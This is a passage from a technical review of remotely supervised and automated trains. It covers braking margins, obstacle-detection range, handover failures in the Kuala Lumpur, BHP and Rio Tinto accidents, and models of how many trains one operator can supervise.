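The length of this wait depends on how late the software normally brakes. Let *v* be the train's speed, *b* the deceleration at which ATO normally brakes and *B* the strongest deceleration available. If ATO fails to start braking at the usual point, the operator can still stop the train at the signal by applying full braking within

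*t* = (*v*/2) × (1/*b* − 1/*B*)

At 80 km/h, with *B* at 1.1 metres per second squared, an ATO that normally brakes at 0.7 leaves the operator 5.8 seconds to notice that it has not started braking. One that brakes at 1.0 leaves only one second, which must also cover the video delay, the operator's reaction time and the brakes' response time. Late braking can shorten the journey, but it makes the software much harder to supervise.

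The two operators had also learned to trust the late braking. They told Braakman and colleagues that they had seen it work repeatedly in this trial and earlier ones, and that supervising ATO felt much the same as driving remotely. This experience would reduce needless interventions, but it also teaches operators to wait, which is the wrong response when ATO fails. The operator at the red signal did not wait, because passing a red signal is so serious for a driver.

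A display could make the decision easier by showing where ATO is due to start braking. If the train passed that point without slowing, the operator would know immediately that something was wrong. Earlier NS tests, which Dressler and colleagues cite, also found that drivers need to be able to tell when the automation is starting to brake.

Even these experienced operators were hesitant to supervise the train when it ran close to its safety margins. They felt confident when it had a long movement authority, or when it approached a red signal slowly with 50 metres to spare. They were less comfortable with ATO running close to the permitted speed, especially on slippery rails, because the remote connection reduced the time they had to intervene.

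One of the two operators also said he was more easily distracted than during remote driving because he had less to do. The runs lasted only 9 to 13 minutes, well under Bainbridge's half hour. One person's remark isn't enough to tell how common this is, but it suggests that attention may start to drift long before the end of a full shift.

The results for the controls themselves are encouraging. Operators could always disengage ATO, and they restarted it after station stops. They sometimes could not engage it at first because the train did not yet meet the conditions for automatic driving. All the tests took place in daylight and good weather, with a safety driver on board.

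### How far ahead the software can detect a person

When an obstacle appears, a remote operator has even less opportunity to help. The Dutch camera detects people only within 50 metres, so Braakman and colleagues estimate that the train can stop in time only at speeds up to about 34 km/h. They assume a one-second reaction time, of which the onboard computers take a little over 0.4 seconds and the rest allows for the camera, the network and the brakes.

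The middle column below gives the team's stopping distances at other speeds. The last column adds five seconds for an operator to examine the picture before the train brakes, a step the trial did not include.

| Speed | Stopping distance if the software brakes | Stopping distance if an operator decides first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 3 m | 10 m |
| 10 km/h | 7 m | 21 m |
| 20 km/h | 20 m | 48 m |
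| 34 km/h | 50 m | 98 m |
| 40 km/h | 68 m | 123 m |
| 80 km/h | 247 m | 358 m |

If an operator had to decide before the train braked, the speed limit would fall from 34 km/h to about 21 km/h. The software therefore has to brake immediately and leave the operator to judge afterwards whether the stop was necessary.

A train travelling at the 34 km/h limit would stop with no distance to spare. To stop 15 metres short of the person, the safety distance in the trial, it could travel at no more than 28 km/h. The sensor box with the unused lidar and a zoom camera detected people at up to 70 metres, which would raise the 34 km/h limit to about 41 km/h, still far below the line speed.

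Drivers in a cab usually see much farther by day. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects earlier measurements from several countries. In German field tests, drivers typically detected a person at 240 metres by day, or at 400 metres if the person wore a safety jacket. At night, both distances fell below 60 metres. With the same brakes and a one-second reaction, a driver who sees someone at 240 metres can stop in time from about 79 km/h.

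The Dutch mannequin wore a reflective vest, so the drivers' median of 400 metres is the closer comparison. That is eight times the camera's range, but the gap is probably somewhat smaller, because half of the drivers' detections came at shorter distances, while the camera worked consistently at 50 metres.

Drivers see farther, but they still cannot prevent most collisions. Tagiew and Balaji cite accident data from an unnamed European region, where drivers could avoid about 28 per cent of collisions in good visibility (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40 per cent) and 12 per cent in all conditions. These figures set a fairly low standard for software to match on fast lines, but a train with a 50-metre range would still lose many of the chances to stop that a driver has by day.

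A remote operator could make up some of the difference. The remote operators Dreßler and colleagues studied in Zurich recognised a high-visibility vest at more than twice the range of the Dutch software, on average. But they were driving and had been told to look for objects. An operator who has watched a self-driving train for an hour may not be looking at the track when someone steps onto it.

### Ways to give the operator more time

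The most effective way to give a remote operator time to understand and act is to stop the train before sending a takeover request. *Neue Arbeitsplätze im automatisierten Bahnverkehr* (Naumann, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workplace that the German Aerospace Center designed on this principle. When an automated train stops because of a door fault or animals on the track, for example, the operator receives a request to take over. The operator assesses the situation, drives the train past the problem and returns it to automatic running. A large wall display shows the traffic in the area to the operator and the dispatchers, so the operator already knows something about the traffic when a request arrives.

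Stopping the train automatically follows Bainbridge's advice to shut a process down automatically when doing so is simple and cheap. It also removes the five-second limit in Schackmann's experiment. Overlooking the reason for a stop mostly causes delay, as long as the operator does not drive on before finding it. The control system could guard against that by keeping the brakes on until the operator identifies the reason.

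The restricted view becomes a problem again once the operator starts driving. Naumann and colleagues report on ARTE, a project that tested remote control by tablet on a diesel train in Lower Saxony. Mental workload was highest and situation awareness lowest when people drove from outside the cab with only a video view. Driving from a control centre was hardest because of the distance from the train and the longer delays.

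Some faults develop while the train is moving. Naumann and colleagues mention an overheating wheel bearing and a gradual loss of sensor quality. An early warning would give the operator time to understand the fault before the train has to stop. Directed alerts would be especially useful here because the train keeps moving while the operator looks for the cause.

Side tasks make sense only if the operator is not also expected to catch mistakes that the onboard AI does not detect. An operator who waits for stopped trains can do other work between requests, and a directed alert could more than make up for the disruption of switching back. But an operator supervising signal readings at 125 km/h cannot also do a visual task. Naumann and colleagues report a survey of 100 people in which about a third said they would be very likely to retrain as remote drivers. Worthwhile extra tasks and periods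 of work in a real cab could make the job more attractive. Time in the cab would also keep up manual skills, which Bainbridge recommended practising every shift if possible.

Running trains more slowly helps with both signals and obstacles, but it greatly lengthens the journey. The eight kilometres between Hengelo and Enschede take just under four minutes at a steady 125 km/h and 16 minutes at 30 km/h. This may be acceptable for an empty train at night, but during the day it would hold up the passenger and freight trains behind. Longer sensor range avoids this delay, but the Dutch system would need about five times its present range to protect a person when the train is travelling at 80 km/h.

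Designers can also remove some of the checking. ETCS Level 2 removes the need to check signals by sending the movement authority by radio, but there is no such substitute for checking for obstacles. Bainbridge wrote that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. On an open line, a railway whose software can detect obstacles only 50 metres ahead would have to run its trains slowly or keep a driver in the cab.

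## What goes wrong when control changes hands?

A handover can fail even when all the equipment works as its designers intended. The people and the software may hold different beliefs about who is driving, which train a command is for, or what state the train is in. Five of these coordination failures matter most for autonomous trains:

- Each side relies on the other to be in charge.
- A person misreads the mode that the train is in.
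- A command or a work crew goes to the wrong train.
- The automation resumes from an outdated picture.
- The dispatcher does not know who is driving.

Remotely supervised main-line trains haven't run enough to build up much of an accident record. The main cases therefore come from a driverless metro and the ore railways of Western Australia, and one of the ore trains involved had a driver.

### Each side relies on the other

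Trains on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line normally run without drivers. On 24 May 2021, a train in passenger service collided in a tunnel with an empty train that an employee was driving manually. The transport ministry's top official, Isham Ishak, chaired the investigating committee, and the minister, Wee Ka Siong, presented its findings. The government owns the line's operator, Prasarana, so this inquiry was less independent than one by a separate accident investigator.

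Mohsen (2021), in *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes*, gives the minister's account in the most detail:

1. At 18:26, one of the two onboard control units on Train 40 failed. Staff emptied the train and sent it to the depot under automatic control, using the second unit.
2. At 20:13, the second unit failed as well. The train lost contact with the control centre and stopped between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations.
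3. The control centre held Train 81, which had 213 passengers on board, at KLCC. A driver was to reset the units on Train 40 and take it south, away from KLCC, to a point near Dang Wangi station where it could return to automatic control.
4. The driver went north instead, towards KLCC.
5. The control centre released Train 81, which headed south on the same track.

The trains collided at 20:33, twenty minutes after the second unit failed. The control centre had held Train 81 for only about ten minutes, according to Malay Mail (2021). Sixty-four people went to hospital, six of them into intensive care.

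The control centre and the driver each knew things that the other needed to know.

| | Control centre | Driver of Train 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of Train 40 | Knew where it had stopped, but needed the driver's reports to follow it from there | Was on the train, but may have been unable to read the track section numbers |
| Direction of Train 40 | Had ordered it south and did not check | Drove north, unintentionally according to the minister |
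| Return to automatic control | Released Train 81 without confirming it | Had not reached the place where it could happen |
| Position of Train 81 | Knew, because it held and then released the train | Not established |

The section numbers could have revealed the mistake, because one number gives a train's position and a second shows which way it is moving. The driver did not report them, and the control centre did not ask for them. Wee faulted both, and said the centre should have made sure the driver had finished and was going the right way before releasing Train 81.

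The automation on Train 81 did not prevent the collision either. Wee said in MalaysiaNow's *Technical problems, communication failure behind LRT collision, says transport minister* (2021) that the centre could not control Train 40 once both units had failed. The committee also wanted a better way to detect trains remotely when they have lost contact, which suggests that the automatic system could not reliably locate them. Train 40 therefore depended on the manual hold on Train 81, and the control centre lifted that hold too early.

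In April 2026, Malaysia's land transport agency shifted some of the blame to poor track maintenance when it upheld a fine of RM100,000 against Rapid Rail, the Prasarana subsidiary that runs the line, as Free Malaysia Today's *Apad upholds RM100,000 compound on Rapid Rail over 2021 LRT crash* (2026) reports. In 2021, Isham had said that maintenance was in order, though he was talking mainly about the trains. According to Bernama's *Rapid Rail Fined RM100,000 For Failing To Ensure Track Safety* (2026), the agency found the "limb rail" unreadable in both directions. This is not a standard railway term, but it may refer to the track markers. If so, the driver could not have reported the numbers even if he followed the procedure. The control centre would still have had good reason to hold Train 81, since it had received no reports.

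The committee made 23 recommendations. Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021) lists a second driver during manual running to check that the first follows the rules, better equipment for dark tunnels, audits of the track markers, and improved remote detection. Isham added that there should have been a checklist. Remote detection looks the most valuable of these, because a second driver in the same tunnel would face the same unreadable markers. The cabinet accepted all the recommendations and the ministry promised to audit progress, according to Malaysiakini's *MOT*, but neither step tests whether the recommendations work.

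The Dutch trial had a milder version of the same problem. After the safety driver took over the dead-man's device from the remote operator, the device no longer showed whether the remote operator, who was driving, was awake.

If the remote operator had fainted with the lever set to power, the desk would still have sent valid messages, so the two-second rule for a lost link would not have stopped the train. The safety driver was watching and could brake, which made the arrangement acceptable for a trial. In a driverless service, the device that checks driver activity has to monitor whoever is driving. The autonomous system that Braakman and colleagues describe has a function that switches off this check. This makes sense while software is driving, but a handover to a remote operator must switch the check back on at the right desk. The Dutch team tried only the button at the desk, which was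 unsuccessful, and a pedal like the one in the cab might work better.

### When a person misreads the mode

*Mode confusion* occurs when a person misreads the state of an automated system and so gives the wrong command or omits a necessary one. The names on the Dutch desk make this mistake more likely, because "remote control" only lets the operator of a self-driving train brake, while "remote driving" gives full control. An operator who has selected neither might discover only in an emergency that the brake lever does not work.

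The runaway and derailment of an ore train on BHP's iron ore railway on 5 November 2018 shows how serious a misunderstanding about a train's state can be. The train had a driver and was not autonomous, so the accident serves only as a comparison. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the national accident investigator, traced it to the way several braking systems worked together. ATSB's *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022) describes a train of 268 ore cars, 2.86 kilometres long and weighing about 42,500 tonnes.

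The locomotive could control the ore cars' air brakes in two ways. The older system lowered the air pressure in a pipe running the length of the train, and the newer one sent electronic commands through a cable. At about 03:38, a cable connector came apart. The electronic system responded with an emergency brake application, and the train stopped on a 1.5 per cent downhill slope.

The brakes were fully on, but the control devices on the disconnected cars were now running on batteries and were designed to shut down and release the brakes after 60 minutes. To hold the train for longer, the driver had to move the brake handle to its emergency position, which would have emptied the air pipe. The driver knew that the electronic system would maintain the brakes, applied the locomotive's own brake and set up its rollaway protection. The driver then left the cab to apply handbrakes without moving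 the handle to emergency.

At 04:38, the brakes released on most of the cars and the train rolled away. The train protection system detected the movement and requested braking through the electronic system, but it could not empty the air pipe itself. The train reached 162 km/h on a line where loaded trains are limited to 60 km/h. After about 91 kilometres, the control centre deliberately derailed it by switching it to the adjacent track at high speed. Nobody was injured.

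The ATSB found causes beyond one driver's forgetfulness. BHP had managed each braking system separately, had not clearly explained why the handle mattered, and relied on drivers to remember it. Other drivers had made the same mistake before, according to the ATSB's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022).

Remote operation makes this lesson more important because many designs treat a stopped train as safe. An operator who sees zero speed and applied brakes also needs to know what is holding the brakes on and how long it can keep doing so. If the brakes depend on a battery, someone may have to reach the train before the battery runs out.

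BHP now requires drivers to complete a form and confirm their actions with the control centre before leaving the cab, and its instructions explain why the handle must be moved. This is an improvement, but the check works only if the form covers the right actions. In 2018, the control centre called the driver every ten minutes, and those calls did not reveal the missing step. Having the train protection system empty the air pipe automatically would rely less on memory. The ATSB identified the missing connection between the two systems as one reason the train could not be stopped. It describes BHP's new procedures but does not report a test of their effect.

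Another Australian runaway, in 2018, involved a cement train at Devonport in Tasmania whose driver had been using remote control equipment. ATSB's *System safety in focus following Devonport cement train runaway and derailment* (2022) repeats the general advice that operators and developers should analyse the safety of complex rail systems as a whole.

### The wrong train

In the BHP accident, a maintenance gang also went to the wrong train. After the loaded train stopped, the dispatcher set the signals on the adjacent track to red to protect it. An empty ore train stopped there at about 03:55. At about 04:22, the gang reported arriving at the 210-kilometre mark to help with the handbrakes. The dispatcher asked the gang to start at the rear of the loaded train and work towards the driver, but it began applying handbrakes to the empty train instead.

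The driver of the loaded train had planned the work assuming that the gang was coming from the other end. The dispatcher had left the two to coordinate because both were now on the ground. The loaded train had already been running away for 24 minutes when the control centre learned of the mistake from the driver of the empty train, at about 05:02.

The mistake may not have changed the outcome. In the 45 minutes before the brakes released, the driver had worked along roughly 110 cars, or about two and a half a minute. The gang arrived 16 minutes before the release. At the driver's pace, each worker could have secured about 40 more cars in that time. Walking to the rear first would have reduced that number.

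The dispatcher had checked the loaded train's position carefully, even asking the driver to read a trackside marker. But there were two trains near that position, and the locomotive number would have told them apart. The ATSB also found that the gang had not confirmed with the driver that the train was protected before starting work, a conversation that might have exposed the mistake. BHP has since required each such gang to have a supervisor responsible for speaking directly to the driver, though the supervisor can still go to the wrong train.

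On an autonomous railway, the equivalent mistake is sending a command to the wrong train. The Mining and Energy Union believes this caused a collision on Rio Tinto's ore railway, also in Western Australia, on 13 May 2024.

In Rio Tinto's AutoHaul system, software drives the trains, and train controllers manage traffic and can send the trains special commands. When something breaks, drivers still do much of the work. *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (Mining and Energy Union, 2024) describes how crews from several bases travel to a disabled train, take away the parts that can still move and bring relief locomotives for the rest. They couple the vehicles on the ground and drive by hand. Control of one stretch of track can therefore pass between software, controllers and several crews during a single recovery.

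According to the union, an autonomous train of 240 loaded cars broke in two at 20:05 on 12 May. A driver took the front part away, leaving 222 cars on the track. A relief locomotive waited to approach them from the north under an override called "On-Site", which Rio Tinto had introduced after an earlier collision. The override lets a train with a driver approach a disabled one, but the driver must contact the person in charge of coupling and stop short of the protected area.

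At about 00:10, the crews heard a mayday call warning of a possible collision. At about 00:23, a second loaded autonomous train ran into the southern end of the 222 cars. Six workers were at the northern end. Two had been on board and got off after the call.

The union believes the controllers sent the override to the train in the south by mistake. That train had nobody on board to notice the error or stop short. The union also argues that the mistake went beyond a single controller's slip, since a supervisor has to check and approve each override.

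This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a party to the dispute, not an investigator. Creamer Media's *Rio Tinto says an iron ore train derailed* (2024) reports that Rio Tinto said nobody had been in the vicinity. After its own reviews, the company said it was confident that its signalling, AutoHaul and procedures were safe, according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision*. That article reports that the recovery train hit the disabled one, while the union says it was a different train coming from the other direction. The ATSB did not take up the case, but the rail safety regulator did, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*. It is well established that an autonomous train hit stationary wagons and that the collision affected 22 wagons and three locomotives.

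If the union's times are right, somebody foresaw the collision about 13 minutes before it happened. Even a heavy train braking at only 0.1 metres per second squared would stop from 80 km/h in less than four minutes. The controllers may have had no working command to stop the train, or may not have known which train to stop, or the times may be wrong. An investigator would have to settle this before anyone could say that a better check on the override would have been enough to prevent the collision.

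Rio Tinto already had the obvious safeguard, approval by a second person, but its value depends on how independently that person checks. If a controller picked the wrong train once in 1,000 commands and a supervisor independently missed one in ten of those errors, only one command in 10,000 would go to the wrong train. A supervisor who looks at the same screen and usually finds nothing wrong is not really independent, and may miss most of the errors.

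A check on the train itself would be stronger. The union says that if a driver is on board when an override arrives, the driver has 30 seconds to respond before the train brakes. An autonomous train could apply the same logic and reject any command meant for a train with a driver unless somebody on board confirms it. According to the union, Rio Tinto suspended the override after the collision. The suspension prevents this mistake but also removes a protection for crews approaching disabled trains.

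### Resuming from an outdated picture

An automated train can drive as designed and still have an accident if the information it starts with is out of date. Train 81 in Kuala Lumpur left KLCC because the control centre treated the track ahead as clear. In the Dutch trial, a confirmed signal reading could stay in effect after the signal had changed. Handing control back to automation always carries this risk, because the train, the traffic or the track may have changed while a human was in control.

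The Dutch train had several failed or awkward handbacks, none of which caused an accident. Braakman and colleagues report that when a run ended somewhere other than its planned destination, the software could not conclude the run or change cabs. A working train could then be unable to turn round because its task list still showed that it had not arrived.

The designers had allowed for one such case, a train that stops at a buffer stop before reaching its planned end point. A more general solution would let a remote operator mark a task as finished or choose the next one. But the operator could then mark the wrong task as finished, which would leave the software with incorrect information about what the train had done.

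In the other failed handbacks, the safety driver had to move the train before the software could continue. On a driverless train, a remote operator would have to move it over the video link and then return control to the mission software.

To resume safely, the software has to know where the train is. It normally measures the distance from the last *balise*, a beacon between the rails at a known position. After a restart, it may not know which balise that was. The Dutch engineers added a method for working it out:

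1. The software compares the train's coordinates with a digital map and finds the two nearest balises.
2. It compares the distance between the two balises with the distance from the train to the farther one. If the balises are farther apart, the train is between them. Otherwise it is beyond one end of the pair.
3. It uses the order of the balises on the map to find the last one behind the train.
4. It calculates what the train's distance counter would have shown at that balise, and measures from there.

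Suppose balises A and B are 400 metres apart. A train 100 metres from A must be between them if it is 300 metres from B, and on the far side of A if it is 500 metres from B.

This is one of the few safeguards in this area with a successful field test. After some adjustment, it gave ATO a reliable position at the start of every day of moving GoA4 tests. But it only establishes the position at startup, and the train could still lose it later. It also depends on an accurate map. Maintenance work changed the infrastructure during the trial, and the team needed time to correct the map data.

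The trial cannot show how often handbacks fail. The total of 49 autonomous runs excludes runs that staff drove manually because of technical or operational restrictions, so the most difficult days may be missing. Most problems came early. By the start of the second and final week of moving tests, the team had a reasonably stable version and made only minor changes after that.

The European use cases propose broader checks before a handback. These checks are still proposals. They would catch a train with no valid position or no mission, but might not catch a valid mission that no longer matches the dispatcher's plan.

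### The dispatcher as a third party

A dispatcher normally contacts a train by calling its driver. On an autonomous train, the right person to call may be a remote operator, an attendant or a driver who has just boarded, and this can change during a journey. A dispatcher who does not know who is driving may give an instruction to someone who can no longer carry it out. No single accident above establishes this failure, but the Kuala Lumpur accident comes close, because the control centre released Train 81 without knowing whether a person or the automation was driving Train 40.

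The dispatcher also has to deal with mismatches between the automation and the traffic plan. Regular trains had priority over the Dutch test runs, so the team could not keep to a fixed timetable. When other trains did not run at the planned times, the safety driver sometimes took control to keep the test train on schedule. At a public demonstration in September 2025, unexpected changes to the journey data interfered with the schedule again.

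Part of the reason is how the train received its instructions. NS built one service that sent journey data to the train, with live updates from the traffic management system of ProRail, which runs the Dutch tracks. A separate service sent the list of tasks, and it had no connection to any production planning system. A dispatcher's change could therefore update the train's timetable without updating the tasks that followed. If the dispatcher sent the train to a different siding, for example, the list might still include coupling to a train in the original one.

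A driver can sort out such a conflict with a short call. With an autonomous train, the dispatcher may have to find the responsible remote operator, explain the change and wait for someone to correct the mission. This extra work would come mostly during disruption, when dispatchers are already busy. The Dutch observers recorded interventions and faults on the train but did not measure the dispatchers' workload, so the amount of extra work is unknown.

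One safeguard is to connect the task list to the traffic management system, so that a single change updates both. The Dutch trial tested the live connection only for journey data. Another safeguard is to show on the dispatcher's screen who controls each train and how to reach them. This display should take its information from the train, because a person who forgets to report a handover may also forget to update a screen.

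On GSM-R, the radio network of Europe's main lines, a dispatcher can use a train's running number to call whoever is driving. After the Dutch software changed cabs, someone still had to enter this number by hand. If a driverless train failed to register its number, or registered it to a radio in an empty cab, the dispatcher's call would not reach the remote operator.

A GSM-R emergency call goes to the cab radios in a defined area so that every driver nearby can stop. A remote operator may be more than 100 kilometres outside that area, as in Utrecht. The network therefore has to route the call by the train's location and include whoever is responsible for the train at that moment.

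The BHP runaway shows how much can depend on these calls. When the loaded train began to move, its driver slipped and knocked the radio off its channel. The control centre first heard that the train was moving at about 04:44, from the driver of an empty train on the next track. The loaded train's driver got through two minutes later. If the empty train had been autonomous, the warning might have come later, unless its sensors could recognise a runaway and report it. The dispatcher then called the drivers of three trains farther along the line and told them to stop, get out and move to safety. If those trains had been driverless, the dispatcher would have had to reach their remote operators instead.

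A warning that reaches everyone can still fail if it is unclear. By the union's account, the mayday call at Rio Tinto went out on the radio channel for the whole control area and identified the crew at risk. The workers on the disabled train got off, but they thought the warning might be about the relief locomotive in the north. The train that hit the wagons came from the south. Including the moving train's name and direction in the call would have given the workers a clearer warning and identified the train that the controllers needed to stop.

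The Dutch team used a Microsoft Teams video call to connect the people on the train with those in Utrecht. This was adequate for planned tests with a safety driver on board, but it cannot replace an emergency radio system, and the team left emergencies out of its tests. A trial of emergency calls should include calls made during a handover, when the network might still route them to the person who has just given up control.

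## How many trains can one person look after?

On a long journey, remote supervision saves staff only if one person covers several trains. A remote operator who watches a single train from start to finish works as long as its driver would have, and the railway also has to pay for the cameras, the data link and the desk. The developer of Moscow's driverless Lastochka plans to give each operator up to four trains. Whether one operator can cover more depends on how often trains need help, how long each problem takes to fix and how many trains need help at once.

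### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can operate at once *fan-out*. It depends on two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a machine can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and *interaction time* is how long a person then needs to get it working well again. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the formula as

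fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The ratio is the number of other machines the person can attend to while the first works alone, and adding 1 includes the first machine.

If each train needs help once every 8 hours and each call takes 12 minutes, the fan-out is 480/12 + 1, or 41 trains. The 8-hour interval is an assumption, but a 12-minute call is plausible. In *Human Factors evaluation of a tablet-based train remote control*, Naumann and Adam (2025) expect a person who takes over from failed automation to drive for 10 to 20 minutes in most cases. With 20-minute calls, the fan-out falls to 25. With 12-minute calls every two hours, it is 11.

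The formula also shows why the quality of the onboard automation matters so much. Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that a machine under direct remote control has almost no neglect time, so it takes up nearly all of a person's attention. Similarly, the Dutch operators in remotely supervised GoA2 had to check signals and watch the track throughout the run, so their fan-out was about one even though software was driving the train.

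Crandall and colleagues treat fan-out as an upper limit for identical machines that work independently. For a mixed fleet, they check whether each machine can work alone long enough for the person to deal with the others. One unreliable train can therefore use up most of an operator's capacity. For example, if a train with a faulty sensor needs attention every 30 minutes, the operator can safely take on only two other trains with 12-minute calls, because all the others might call while the first is running alone, and three calls would take 36 minutes.

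People also tend to manage fewer machines than the formula predicts. Olsen and Goodrich explain that every extra machine gives the operator more to remember, which makes each intervention take longer. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), an earlier study found little benefit in giving one person more than about eight simulated search robots, though its researchers expected the limit to vary with the task.

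Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated one person supervising several uncrewed aircraft. When they added waiting times to the model, the number of aircraft one person was predicted to manage fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because of delays caused by lost situation awareness. When the automation acted by itself unless the operator objected, the number still fell by 36 per cent. The same reductions would reduce 41 trains to about 14 and 26 respectively. These figures are only a rough guide, because a train can stop and wait more easily than an aircraft.

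### How long a train waits

A fan-out of 41 requires the operator to be busy all the time and the trains to call at perfectly regular intervals. Real calls come at random, so some trains have to wait while the operator deals with others.

The simplest model of this is a queue with one operator. Calls arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and their lengths vary randomly around an average of 12 minutes. With *N* trains that each call once every 8 hours, the operator is busy for a fraction *ρ* = *N*/40 of the time. The average wait before the operator answers is

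wait = 12 minutes × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)

| Trains | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait | Calls that wait more than 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 1 minute | 1% |
| 10 | 25% | 4 minutes | 4% |
| 20 | 50% | 12 minutes | 14% |
| 30 | 75% | 36 minutes | 40% |

At 20 trains, less than half the fan-out, the operator is free half the time, but a call goes unanswered for 12 minutes on average. The train then stands for another 12 minutes while the operator deals with the call, unless the operator can get it moving sooner. On a busy line, a 24-minute stop is long enough to stop several trains behind the first.

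The model somewhat overestimates waiting times because it allows trains that are already waiting to call again. If every call took exactly 12 minutes, the average wait at 20 trains would also halve to 6 minutes. With either correction, waiting times would still rise steeply well before the operator is fully occupied, so a railway that wants quick answers has to employ operators who are often free.

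### When many trains call at once

Snow can cover the cameras of every train on a line, a network failure can cut off a whole region, and a faulty software update can stop an entire fleet. Neither the formula nor the queueing model accounts for these shared causes, because both treat each train's problems as independent.

Suppose snow stops ten of an operator's 20 trains at the same moment, and each still takes 12 minutes to deal with. The last train waits 108 minutes, and the average wait is 54 minutes. If a software fault stops all 20, the last one waits almost four hours. The railway needs enough people for its worst days, even if the average rate of calls over a year stays the same.

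The mobile network is a likely source of such failures. *Analyses of all data collected during the tests* (Albers, Braakman and de Ruiter, 2026) reports that the Dutch connection was affected by heavy cloud, the music festival near Enschede, and passing double-decker trains full of rush-hour passengers. Crowded trains are a particular problem because they run when the line is busiest and a stopped train causes the most delay. Adding remote operators does not help if the network fails completely, because none of them can reach the trains.

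Railways can reduce some of these risks by installing new software on a few trains first, using two mobile networks, and keeping drivers on call near the line. Rio Tinto still sends drivers out to disabled trains, although its ore trains normally run without them. A fair calculation of the staff saved has to account for these reserve drivers.

### What German control-room designs propose

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have worked on the remote operator's job for several years. *From GoA2 to Remote Operation*, by Naumann and Brandenburger, describes their concept, in which an operator is responsible for an area instead of a fixed set of trains. Any driverless train in the area can call the operator. Between calls, the operator plans, communicates and monitors the traffic.

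Several operators can share calls more easily when they cover an area. In the queueing example, a call waits 12 minutes on average when two operators have 20 trains each, but 4 minutes if they share all 40 trains and whoever is free answers. But Naumann and Adam found in their first tablet test that remote drivers need to know the route, so a railway cannot send every call to the next free person in the country.

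ATO-Cargo, a German project on automated freight trains, developed two layouts for such a centre. In one, every desk can both monitor trains and drive them, so the railway can assign operators flexibly. The other has separate desks for monitoring the fleet and for driving a single train. This lets one person keep monitoring the other trains while a colleague drives, but every intervention involves a handover between two people, who both have to understand the fault.

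The project used an overheated wheel bearing as an example. Today, trackside sensors detect the heat, the dispatcher stops the train and its driver walks back to inspect the bearing. In the new procedure, the dispatcher stops the train directly. The remote operator then studies the data, decides whether the train can move and, if so, drives it to a nearby track for a closer check. If the bearing is damaged, someone has to go there to repair it. A call like this could take much longer than 12 minutes, and a few such calls would raise the average considerably.

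Naumann and Dreßler suggest in *Tasks, roles, and workplaces in highly automated rail* that the job be on-call, with operators doing other railway work until an alarm comes. They propose this mainly to prevent monotony and the loss of attention that comes with it. It would also make a low ratio of trains to operators affordable. In the example, an operator with ten trains is busy with calls for only a quarter of the time, but the railway loses little if the rest of the shift is productive.

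None of these designs has a tested number of trains per operator. The Dutch, Swiss and German field trials gave each remote operator one train at a time. The closest test in the road sector, the Scania study, used a simulated fleet of ten trucks. Measuring a ratio for main-line railways would require a long trial that covers many trains, records every call and includes bad weather.

### Staff time in four Dutch yards

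Remote driving can save some staff time even with one operator per train, because the operator does not have to travel to the train. Albers and colleagues estimated this for a single train movement at each of four places in the Netherlands. They added up the time for walking, taxis, preparing the train, driving, changing cabs and setting points by hand.

| Place | Driver on board | Remote driving | Saving | Saving without the taxi margin |
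|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enschede | 19.5 min | 12.0 min | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Groningen | 45.9 min | 12.4 min | 72.9% | 60% |
| Utrecht Cartesiusweg | 26.4 min | 25.5 min | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Lelystad | 45.4 min | 29.4 min | 35.0% | 3% |

The average saving is 37.5 per cent. At Groningen, most of the saving comes from avoiding the driver's taxi ride back from the yard. At Utrecht and Lelystad, somebody has to set the points by hand, so the figures for remote operation include the working time of a second person in the yard.

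The figures in the last column depend heavily on an assumption not shown there. Albers and colleagues took taxi times from an online map and added 15 minutes for late taxis and traffic. Some margin is reasonable because drivers do wait for taxis, but without the extra 15 minutes, the saving at Lelystad almost disappears and the average for the four places falls to about 26 per cent.

The estimates also assume that the remote operator can prepare the train as quickly as a driver on board, in a little over four minutes. That figure is based on one measurement. The Dutch desk could not do this. Funke, Haber and colleagues (2026), in *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving*, expect local staff to keep preparing trains in the first useful version of the system. If one of them has to walk or take a taxi to the train, much of the saving in travel time is lost.

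Albers and colleagues list further reasons for caution. They left out breakdowns, extra breaks from screen work and the slower driving that remote operators often prefer. Cutting one person's work in a yard from four hours to three does not save a job. A yard may also need more staff than before while it handles both remote and ordinary trains. They strongly advise against drawing firm conclusions, and describe the results as showing where remote driving could help. That seems right, since the savings in the four examples range from almost none to nearly three quarters.

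Remote driving increased the number of staff in the trial because the train still needed a driver on board, an arrangement Funke and colleagues call "non-viable" for a train operator. If the movement at Enschede occupied a driver on board for 19.5 minutes and a remote operator for 12, it would take 31.5 minutes of staff time, over 60 per cent more than today.

For trains with no driver on board, Funke and colleagues want the remote operator to have the railway's safety radio, a remote version of the ETCS display, and a data link that makes the train brake automatically if the link fails. The radio is the hardest of these to reconcile with a high ratio of trains to operators. Dispatchers' calls and emergency alerts must always reach a responsible operator who answers them, but an operator with 20 trains may be driving one when an alert comes in for another. The centre therefore needs a colleague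 who can answer at once, which again limits how far it can reduce staff.

Funke and colleagues expect that somebody will most likely still have to monitor fully automated (GoA4) shunting and respond to alerts. The remote operator might only have to bring an ordinary passenger train with its own motors to the nearest station or depot, where local staff could take over. A train with a separate locomotive might also need remote coupling.

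### Should an attendant stay on board?

The choice between GoA3 and GoA4 partly determines who deals with problems, because at GoA4 the remote operator has no staff on board to help.

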